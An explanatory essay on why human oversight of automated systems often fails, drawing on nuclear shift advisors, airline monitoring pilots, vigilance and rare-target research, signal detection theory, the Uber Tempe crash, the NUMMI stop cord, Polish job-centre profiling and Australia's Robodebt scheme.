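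The staff also checked Ebersole's example with the investigator in charge of the Air Florida case, who told them that a third crew member would not have prevented the crash. The cockpit recording supports Ward more than Ebersole. The first officer gave the captain a second perspective when he remarked during the take-off run that the engine readings looked wrong, but the captain continued. Still, we can learn little about control rooms from a single crash, because an accident there can unfold over hours and an advisor has time to make his case. The staff also cited the good record of two-person cockpits since the mid-1960s, which is weak evidence because flying was becoming safer for many other reasons.

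The NRC published its policy in October 1985. The following February, it wrote to plants to ask whether they would combine the posts or keep a separate advisor under an approved programme.

Keeping a separate advisor didn't guarantee that he would be available. Plants need people for many emergency tasks, and an advisor who spends a normal shift waiting is an obvious candidate. A memo in the files of the NRC had argued that he should not have fire brigade duties, because the control room would need him in an emergency. Some plants nevertheless made him leader of the fire brigade, even though the crew may need an engineer during a serious fire to work out what is happening to the reactor. Partlow (1992), writing for the NRC in April, told one plant's operator that the staff planned no further action on this practice while they reviewed it.

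The NRC's *Issue 175* reports that in 1993, 20 of the 79 sites that still had a dedicated advisor kept him only on call. NRC staff doubted that an on-call advisor could stay sufficiently aware of the plant's condition. Some advisors also led the fire brigade or handled communications during an event. Researchers then studied staffing at seven plants and found that none had used a systematic method to decide how many people it needed. The NRC warned the industry but concluded that it lacked grounds for new general requirements, and it closed the issue in 1996.

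The role as designed ended through a series of concessions by the regulator, which had reasonable arguments for each. Plants saved staff, and supervisors preferred advice from people who had run a reactor. The combined role may even have been an improvement, but it didn't provide a second opinion from outside the crew, and a safety analyst would have been wrong to keep assuming that it did.

### The monitoring pilot

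On an airliner with two pilots, one flies and the other monitors, checking the instruments and the flying pilot's actions and speaking up about mistakes. Airlines used to call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying", a title that didn't mention the role's main task.

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors had played a part, and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of them (84%). According to the Flight Safety Foundation's digest, the NTSB counted 70 errors of this kind. Of these, 53 were failures to catch another error that helped cause the accident, and 12 were failures to catch one that contributed to it.

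In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues followed this up with confidential reports that pilots had sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Other research on such reports found that monitoring pilots, like the nuclear advisors, had other duties. In 35 of 107 incidents involving distraction, the pilot who was not flying said these duties had kept them from catching an error in time. In 13 of those 35, the other duty was head-down work, most commonly paperwork or programming the flight computer.

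In 2003 the FAA adopted the title "pilot monitoring" in its guidance on cockpit procedures. It later required airlines to train pilots in monitoring, and since March 2019 it has also required the pilot who is not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manuals. Unlike the advisor's post, the monitoring role became more specific over time and more central to the job.

The accident record can't show whether the new title or training made flying safer, because airlines introduced them alongside better terrain warnings and other improvements, while accident rates were already falling. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman, who studied checklists and monitoring for NASA, rode in the cockpit on 60 ordinary airline flights. In 2010 they reported about 900 departures from procedure, most of them minor. Crews had caught fewer than one in five, even though the role was established by then.

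It probably survived largely because airlines did not have to create the post. The second pilot was already in the cockpit, with her own instruments and a licence to fly the aircraft. She might be the one flying on the next flight, so a colleague had reason to accept her corrections. However, this arrangement makes the check less independent, because the two pilots share training and habits and may misread the same warning in the same way. Ebersole feared the same loss of independence when the NRC proposed to combine the nuclear posts.

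### Decoupling

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is an influential account of why organisations have posts and departments that do not affect their work. It starts from what outsiders expect. If regulators, investors and newspapers come to believe that every responsible chemical company has a safety officer, a company that appoints one gains their confidence, whether or not the officer makes its plants safer. Meyer and Rowan call such shared beliefs about proper organisation "myths", meaning that organisations adopt them without checking whether they work, though some may be true.

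If the new officer stopped production whenever she had doubts, she would disrupt schedules and cost the company money, but if the company abolished her post, it would lose the confidence it had gained. Managers can avoid both losses by keeping the post and running the plant as before, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Decoupling lasts longest when nobody looks closely at results, so organisations tend to replace goals that outsiders could check with vaguer ones. For example, a hospital promises to treat patients rather than to cure them. An instruction that "a human reviews every output" is similarly vague if nobody counts the faults that the reviews catch.

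Decoupling is one way nominal oversight arises, and it does not require dishonesty. The managers may sincerely believe that appointing a safety officer was the responsible thing to do. Decoupling could also explain why workers in a car plant learn not to pull the plant's stop cord, or why auditors sign whatever accounts they receive.

Of the historical roles, the shift technical advisor fits decoupling best. A plant had to have an advisor, and keeping one on call met the requirement with little effect on how the control room ran. But plants did not hide what they were doing, and the NRC looked into it repeatedly. A shortage of staff explains the fire brigade duties at least as well as a wish to appear responsible does. Decoupling also does not explain the merger, because the NRC changed its own requirement after an open argument about safety, partly to give engineering knowledge more influence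 over the work.

The elector is a poor example of decoupling, even though states kept the formal post without its original purpose. Nobody pretends that electors deliberate, and they stay closely tied to the result of the popular vote. Some states fine electors who depart from it. The post lost its old function because voters and parties gave it a new one. Decoupling does not apply to Bentham's scheme either, because no organisation ever adopted it.

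The difference affects which remedy would work. If a role has become decoupled, a regulator can measure what its holder achieves and publish the results. Measurement would not have made Hamilton's electors exercise independent judgement, because the people who could have insisted on it did not want it.

### What a few chosen cases can show

One case can refute a general claim, as the advisor's history refutes the claim that a post will do its intended work simply because a regulator requires it. Cases can also reveal mechanisms that designers can look for in new roles, such as the way an underused specialist collects emergency duties. But the three failures among the four cases here can't be used to estimate how often planned roles fail. People write histories of the Panopticon and the Electoral College partly because they turned out so differently from the plan, while roles that worked as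 intended attract fewer historians.

The NTSB's 84% has the same limitation, although it comes from a careful study. The NTSB selected flights that had crashed or nearly crashed, so the figure measures how common poor monitoring was among those flights. To work out how much poor monitoring raises the chance of an accident, an airline would also need to know how common it is on flights that end safely.

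Three hypothetical rates of poor monitoring show how much this matters. If monitoring were poor on 84% of all flights, accidents would be equally likely with poor or good monitoring. At 50%, an accident would be about five times as likely with poor monitoring as with good, and at 20%, 21 times as likely. The NTSB's figure is compatible with all three rates. Dismukes and Berman's observations suggest that small lapses are very common on safe flights, but they counted minor departures from procedure that the NTSB might have ignored, so their results do not show which rate is closest to the truth.

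The choice of accidents also affects how large a problem looks. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in about 15 accidents, or about 9% of the total, the crew had not correctly used the teamwork principles that airlines teach. The GAO looked at teamwork in general, so its 9% and the NTSB's 84% measure different things. But much of the difference arises because the NTSB chose accidents in which it already knew that the crew had made errors.

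To estimate how often planned roles fail, a researcher would need a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. The NRC's 1979 report could supply part of it, because besides the advisor it recommended other changes, including new responsibilities for shift supervisors, new shift handover procedures, and two support centres at each plant. The researcher could then trace what became of each change, including those nobody has had reason to write about.

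## Whether the overseer notices the fault

An overseer who fills her role as designed can protect people only if she notices that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied how well people notice such things since the Second World War. Many of the people they observed were trained, willing and looking in the right direction, but still missed a large share of what they were looking for.

Researchers distinguish several ways of missing a fault. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. It can occur without automation, for example in a lookout scanning an empty sea. *Complacency* means checking a machine too seldom because it has worked well so far. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

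Suppose a radiologist uses software that marks possible tumours. If she finds fewer tumours in her second hour than in her first, that is a vigilance decrement. If she stops opening the scans that the software has cleared, that is complacency. If she opens a scan while fully alert and reports a tumour because the software marked one, even though the image shows a harmless cyst, that is automation bias.

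In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. The cause of a missed fault still matters for choosing a remedy, since a rest break may restore a tired observer but do nothing for one who trusts the software too much.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate and built a laboratory version of the task. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the observer had to report. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes and other accounts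 give 12 in half an hour, so at most one movement in a hundred was a skip.

Mackworth's observers missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last half-hour of a two-hour watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on military crews, reports that many later experiments reproduced the result. Performance usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15.

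Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Observers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others waited for a telephone message while they watched. They did worse than usual until it came, an hour into the watch, and then improved sharply. Mackworth warned a further group to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display seemed to be in a danger zone, but this made no difference.

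In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude from these results that interruptions and feedback help but urging people to pay attention does not. The telephone message complicates this slightly, because it was both an interruption and an instruction to try harder. But the warning about the danger zone, which is closer to a manual's instruction that "the operator shall remain attentive", had no effect.

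The size of the decrement depends on the task. In one experiment, the performance of people watching three displays declined from the first signal, while in others people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats this conflict as unresolved. Even the observers whose performance did not decline missed signals throughout, so finding no decrement in a control room does not show that the people there notice faults.

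### Rare targets

The clock's signal vanished in an instant, but many overseers examine something that stays in front of them until they decide. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this contrast for breast screening, where three or four women in every thousand have cancer and the radiologist can look at each image for as long as she needs. One might expect rarity to matter less here.

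In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures a little like X-rays of luggage. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but observers had become used to answering "no" and did so sooner.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked whether these observers had failed to see the tool or had seen it just after pressing the wrong key. They gave 20 young adults 1,400 searches each and let half of them reverse their previous answer. Observers who couldn't do this missed 10% of tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when only 2% did. The rates for those who could were 4% and 10%, respectively.

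The result suggests that any overseer who works quickly should have an "undo" button, which is easy to add, but the button doesn't eliminate the problem. The experiment had ten people in each group, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect of rarity, and misses did rise from 4% to 10%. When Wolfe and others repeated the test with harder images that looked more like real luggage, the effect persisted even though observers could correct themselves. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

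Most other remedies have worked poorly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven, including forcing people to slow down. The only one that raised detection was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. Mind wandering may explain these poor results. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

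Rarity also affects detection within a category of targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer may therefore catch many faults each day and still be poor at noticing unusual ones, which may be the ones that matter. However, people played the game for fun, and nobody's safety depended on them.

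### Sensitivity and response threshold

An overseer may fail to report a fault because they cannot tell it from a sound output or because they are reluctant to report it. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, separates these two causes, which a miss rate alone does not.

In a simple model, each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Suspiciousness varies among both sound and faulty outputs, but faulty ones look more suspicious on average. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. She flags every output that looks more suspicious than her *response threshold*, which researchers usually call the criterion. If she lowers it, she catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

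Sensitivity follows from the share of faults she flags (the hit rate) and the share of sound outputs she flags (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty. She flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones, so she catches 8 of the 10 faults but also flags about 50 of the 990 sound outputs. Only 14% of her roughly 58 flags are right. Her sensitivity (d′) is respectable, at 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5, but most of her flags are wrong because sound outputs far outnumber faulty ones.

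So six of every seven times she stops the work, there is no fault. Her colleagues may complain, or she may lose confidence in her judgement, and either could lead her to flag less often. If she raises her threshold and her sensitivity stays the same, the figures change as follows.

| False-alarm rate | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | 50 | 14% |
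| 1% | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 1 | 73% |

By most everyday standards she has improved. Counting misses and false alarms together, she makes about 52 errors at the lowest threshold in the table and about 8 at the highest. 0.1% is almost exactly the false-alarm rate that minimises her total errors. An overseer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss nearly three-quarters of the faults.

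The overseer should accept more false alarms only if a missed fault is worse than a needless flag. If it is R times worse, she should flag an output when its appearance is at least 99/R times as likely for a faulty output as for a sound one, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. With a 5% false-alarm rate, her threshold is a ratio of about 2.7, which is optimal if R is about 36. Role specifications seldom give R, so she has to guess it from how people react when she stops the work.

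*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, hits and false alarms both fall, as they do when people require more evidence before reporting a target. Searchers also look at fewer objects in each image, so reluctance to report does not fully explain the decline.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting a signal over time but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. To reconcile these findings, Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each with a standard held in memory. A 1995 review of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a much wider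 range of tasks.

An observer may stop attending for a while. She then makes no reports, correct or mistaken, so in the averages the lapse looks like a stricter threshold for reporting combined with lower sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite recent experiments designed to separate these causes, which showed stricter thresholds and lapses of attention more consistently than a loss of sensitivity.

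If that is right, designers often work on the wrong part of the problem. A sharper display makes faults easier to distinguish, but an overseer who must be nearly certain before she acts will still let doubtful cases pass, and the display cannot help her while she is thinking about something else.

### Bainbridge's argument

Researchers on human oversight still cite "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about operators of automated factories and power plants. She argued that designers who automate a process tend to leave people with work they cannot do, including monitoring the process.

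1. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it more reliably or efficiently than a person.
2. They cannot automate everything, so they leave the operator to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.
3. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
4. An automatic alarm must therefore do the routine watching. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and that person has the same difficulty.
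5. To judge the machine's decisions, the operator must know what a correct decision would be. If designers can specify the rules completely, a computer applies them faster and weighs more factors than she can, so she cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. She can only ask whether the result looks acceptable.
6. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, her sense of what looks acceptable is a poor standard for checking it.

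Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She added that the problem gets worse with time, because operators who seldom run the process lose the skill to take it over.

The premise that people can monitor effectively for only about half an hour relies on Mackworth, and it is too strong. His observers still caught more than 70% of the skips at the end of two hours. That rate would be too low for the only protection against a meltdown, but well worth having against minor faults. But the observers already missed about one in six skips during the first half-hour, so an employer who rotates staff every 30 minutes should still expect some misses.

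The premises about judging decisions hold only for some tasks, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A railway controller could not work out the best timetable for a whole region in her head, but she can see that a proposed one puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a wrong output looks as plausible as a right one and the overseer has no quick independent test.

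### When the machine has already given an answer

The operator Bainbridge describes mostly watches a machine that runs by itself. Many overseers of AI systems instead receive a recommendation and decide whether to accept it. They have something to do in every case, which should help against boredom, but they see the machine's answer before forming their own.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of computer help in 1999. Students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events on a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that announced events, usually correctly. When the computer failed to announce an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for the same events among students who had only the gauges. The students with the computer also sometimes followed its wrong recommendations, even when gauges they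 knew to be reliable contradicted it.

Doctors show the same tendency. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists several flawed assumptions about overseers, including the belief that automation does not influence human judgement. Its example is an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, and each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

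Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, though only five of the 27 radiologists were in the most experienced group.

These figures do not directly measure harm to patients, because a wrong category is not always a missed cancer. They also compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice. But the experiment may understate the problem in one respect, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to buy software with that error rate, and radiologists who saw an error only once a week would have less reason to look for one.

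An obvious response is to have the system explain its outputs, and EDPS recommends that systems give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale. In 2021, Maia Jacobs and colleagues tested explanations with 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. The clinicians decided some cases alone and others with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly increase how often their choices agreed with those of an expert panel. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly worse than when they decided alone.

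An explanation can still help if it exposes a false premise, because it gives the reader something to check. But a brief explanation of a wrong answer may only make the answer more convincing.

Training is the other common suggestion. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged about 73%, and the others about 85%. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial could not measure how much it helped, but the errors still lowered trained doctors' scores. The trial used GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that gives overseers less practice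 at spotting them, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

Overseers may also lack the time to check carefully. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve experts oversaw grades that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to collect ideas for better interfaces and did not measure how many wrong grades people catch. Still, the frustration is understandable, because regrading every answer cancels the work saved by using the AI system. Checking only suspicious answers requires a way to identify them.

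### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and the automated system and taking over if necessary. She also had to look at a screen in the centre of the dashboard and tag events for engineers to review.

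According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. When it detected that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid needless emergency stops. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The company was relying on the safety driver to respond when the car would otherwise have braked by itself.

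The driver was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber prohibited drivers from using phones and had installed a camera facing the driver, so supervisors could have checked whether she followed the rule, but they rarely looked at the recordings.

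Complacency explains what happened better than a vigilance decrement does. The car had been in control for about 19 minutes, long enough for attention to fade, but the driver had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. A driver who has sat through many uneventful trips has learned that she can look away and nothing will happen, which is true on nearly every trip. This driver also broke a rule she knew, so her willingness to do the job was in question as well as her ability to stay alert.

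Until late 2017, a few months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat to handle the data. The NTSB found that removing the second person had worsened the effects of Uber's weak supervision. After the crash, Uber returned to two people in each car and began to monitor drivers in real time.

### Adding a second overseer

Adding a second overseer to the invented control room would raise the share of faults stopped from 55% to about 80% if the two failed independently, but people who do the same job may not fail independently.

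In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared students working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight task like the earlier one. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to miss events that the computer failed to announce, and just as likely to follow it when it was wrong. Teaching participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow the computer when it was wrong, but no less likely to miss events. In 2001 Mosier and colleagues reported that a second crew member did not reduce these errors among professional airline pilots either. Having people work in pairs was also one of the seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried without success for missed rare targets.

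These results are evidence only against having two people look at the same display at the same time and hear the same advice. A wrong suggestion can mislead both, and each may relax because the other is watching. If each person in the control room stopped only 33% of faults as a result, the pair would stop 1 − 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 55%, about the same share as one person used to stop alone.

Even if both overseers try as hard as they would alone, a shared blind spot removes much of the benefit of having a second one. Under the "high" level of dependence in Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook, the chance that the second overseer misses a fault the first missed rises from 45% to about 73%. The pair then stops about 67% of faults instead of 80%.

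Uber's second employee was there mainly to handle the data, not to watch the road as well. But with him in the car, the driver had less need to look at the screen, and she would have found it awkward to watch television beside a colleague. Nobody can know whether his presence would have prevented the crash.

An organisation that wants independent checks has to arrange for them, for example by asking the second reviewer to judge each case before she sees the machine's answer or her colleague's. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, in some places without knowing each other's conclusion. Another way to keep readers alert is to plant extra test cases among the images, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did no better than double screening.

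Independent reviewers will also disagree, so somebody has to decide whether to act when only one of them flags an output. The instruction "two people must review every output" doesn't specify this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and two overseers each flag 80% of faults and 5% of sound outputs, independently of each other. If the organisation acts when either overseer flags an output, the pair catches 9.6 faults on average but raises about 97 false alarms, so only 9% of the flagged outputs are faulty. If it acts only when both do, false alarms fall to about 2.5, but the pair catches 6.4 faults, fewer than the 8 that one overseer would catch alone.

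## Whether the overseer is free to intervene

An overseer who notices a fault may be unable to act on it. Uber's safety driver had a brake pedal, and the company expected her to use it. Many overseers are less free to act, because their employers give them the right to intervene but not enough time to do so, or make trouble for them when they do.

Freedom to intervene has three parts. *Formal authority* is the right to stop or change something, granted by a rule or job description. *Practical means* are the time, controls and information an overseer needs to use that right. *Safety from reprisal* means that she will not lose pay, a promotion or her manager's goodwill for using it. A designer can grant formal authority in one sentence, but time and controls cost money, and safety from reprisal depends on how managers behave long after the designer has left. An overseer can therefore easily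 end up with formal authority but neither the means nor the safety to use it.

Some overseers lack even the authority to intervene. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades after the government cancelled exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

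### The stop cord

In 1984 General Motors and Toyota opened a joint car plant, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), in Fremont, California. The US radio programme This American Life told the plant's story in 2010. GM had run the site alone until 1982, and former workers remembered that nobody stopped the assembly line in those years, even for a serious defect.

Toyota hung a cord along its assembly line. A worker who saw a problem pulled it, which lit a sign and played a tune, and a team leader came to help. The line stopped only if they hadn't solved the problem by the time the car reached the end of the work station. Workers had the authority to pull the cord, could reach it, and had a colleague whose job was to respond. Managers treated a pull as useful information, and workers did stop the line.

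About 85% of NUMMI's first workers came from the old GM plant, so a change of workforce can't explain the difference. But the cord was only one of many changes. The workers had been laid off for two years, Toyota had taken some of them to Japan for training, and the new company had promised to avoid layoffs.

GM then tried to introduce the system at its plant in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, and failed. Larry Spiegel, a manager who had worked at NUMMI, went there to help. He recalled, in an exchange reprinted by Lean Blog (2015), that too many people were convinced they did not need to change. GM had threatened to close Van Nuys, but the workers didn't believe it, whereas those at Fremont had already seen their plant close. GM did close Van Nuys, in 1992. Spiegel's reasons concern the whole production system and don't show how often anyone at Van Nuys stopped the line or what happened to those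 who did, so the plant is weak evidence about the cord itself.

A comparison between two other plants bears on this more directly. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) cites a BBC report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs only twice a week. The blog, written by a management consultant, attributes the difference to fear and mistrust at Ford. That explanation is plausible, but the counts alone do not establish it, because the plants differed in size and products, and a pull disrupts work less where it usually brings help without stopping the line. Still, a new truck plant very likely had more than two problems a week worth reporting.

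Labour critics dispute the favourable account of NUMMI. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* describes Toyota's methods as making jobs more repetitive and stressful. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, who wrote about the plant in the 1980s, called the system "management by stress". In their view, managers can also use the cord to see which workers are struggling, and if nobody pulls it, they can conclude that the line has slack and speed it up. Even a worker who is safe from punishment for any single pull may therefore have reason to think about what her pulls reveal.

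### Advisers who could overrule the computer

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The system scored 24 items. Eight, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and an adviser filled in the other 16 during an interview. Roughly a third of people were placed in the third profile, and most job centres had little to offer them. They had no appeal procedure, so the adviser was their main protection against a wrong result.

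Advisers had the formal authority to change a profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report government figures showing that advisers did so in 0.58% of cases. At that rate, an adviser with the average caseload of 234 people would have changed one or two profiles. Many advisers knew how to overrule the computer but seldom did, since 49.3% had used the option at least once.

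One reason was that advisers had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. An adviser who wanted to change the result also had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

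The job centres did not think that the computer was nearly always right, though such accuracy could also explain a low override rate. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called the system useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Suppose, for illustration, that only 5% of profiles were wrong. Advisers would then have corrected less than 12% of the errors, even if every override corrected a wrong profile.

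Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that advisers who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it instead. Their earlier article describes how advisers could do this. The software's list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one adviser ticked "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills" for a homeless person, depending on what she took the real difficulty to be. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

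The 0.58% therefore understates how much advisers influenced the results. But an adviser who adjusted the answers left no justification for anyone to check, and the job seeker had no way to object because they could not see the answers. By recording only open disagreement, the ministry gave advisers a reason to disagree in secret. An official who looked only at the recorded overrides could have concluded that the advisers were satisfied with the algorithm.

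Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) points out that earlier research on why people defer to such systems concentrated on cognitive limits. For the Polish case, she identifies factors in policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. If officials had seen only automation bias, they would probably have offered the advisers training, which would not have made interviews longer or managers more tolerant.

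Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, not the advisers, challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that the government should have defined the scope of the data in an act of parliament. The government abolished the system the following year.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. The tax office's record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand money she did not owe.

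EDPS uses Robodebt as its example of overseers who lacked fitting intentions. In its account, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices and had the power and understanding to override them, but many processed notices without proper review because managers set volume targets.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, however, found in 2023 that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. Before the scheme, compliance officers examined mismatches between tax and benefit records and could ask employers for details. From 2016, the department instead wrote to people and asked them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years before, the computer averaged their income and calculated a debt. The commission described business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews'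 *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

The commission's account better explains the scheme's main failure. For many debts, no member of staff reviewed the notice, and the department in effect left the checking to the people it accused. EDPS's description fits some of the work better, since staff handled cases in the early trial and took on more after public criticism in 2017, and some worked under pressure to close cases quickly.

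Some staff who saw the problem also wanted to fix it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to warn that the scheme was raising false debts. But she had no authority over the method, and the government went on using it for more than two years.

The two accounts call for different remedies. The department could have dropped the targets and audited the reviews if staff had neglected them, but if the department had removed the reviewers, it first needed to put them back. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the report's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". A human who could check only the arithmetic would not have been enough, because the averaging was unlawful even when the arithmetic was right. The reviewer would have needed the authority to reject the method.

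According to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023), the scheme wrongfully recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, and officials ignored serious questions about its legality. The government responded by creating thousands of permanent jobs. With more staff, somebody is more likely to look at a case, but an employee who raises concerns, as Taylor did, also needs a superior who is required to answer them.

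### Who takes the blame

An overseer can be formally responsible for a system she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

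One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Elish argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so a designer who assigns them that role has already made failure likely. The pilots did make mistakes, but an account that begins with those mistakes leaves out the decisions that put the pilots in that position.

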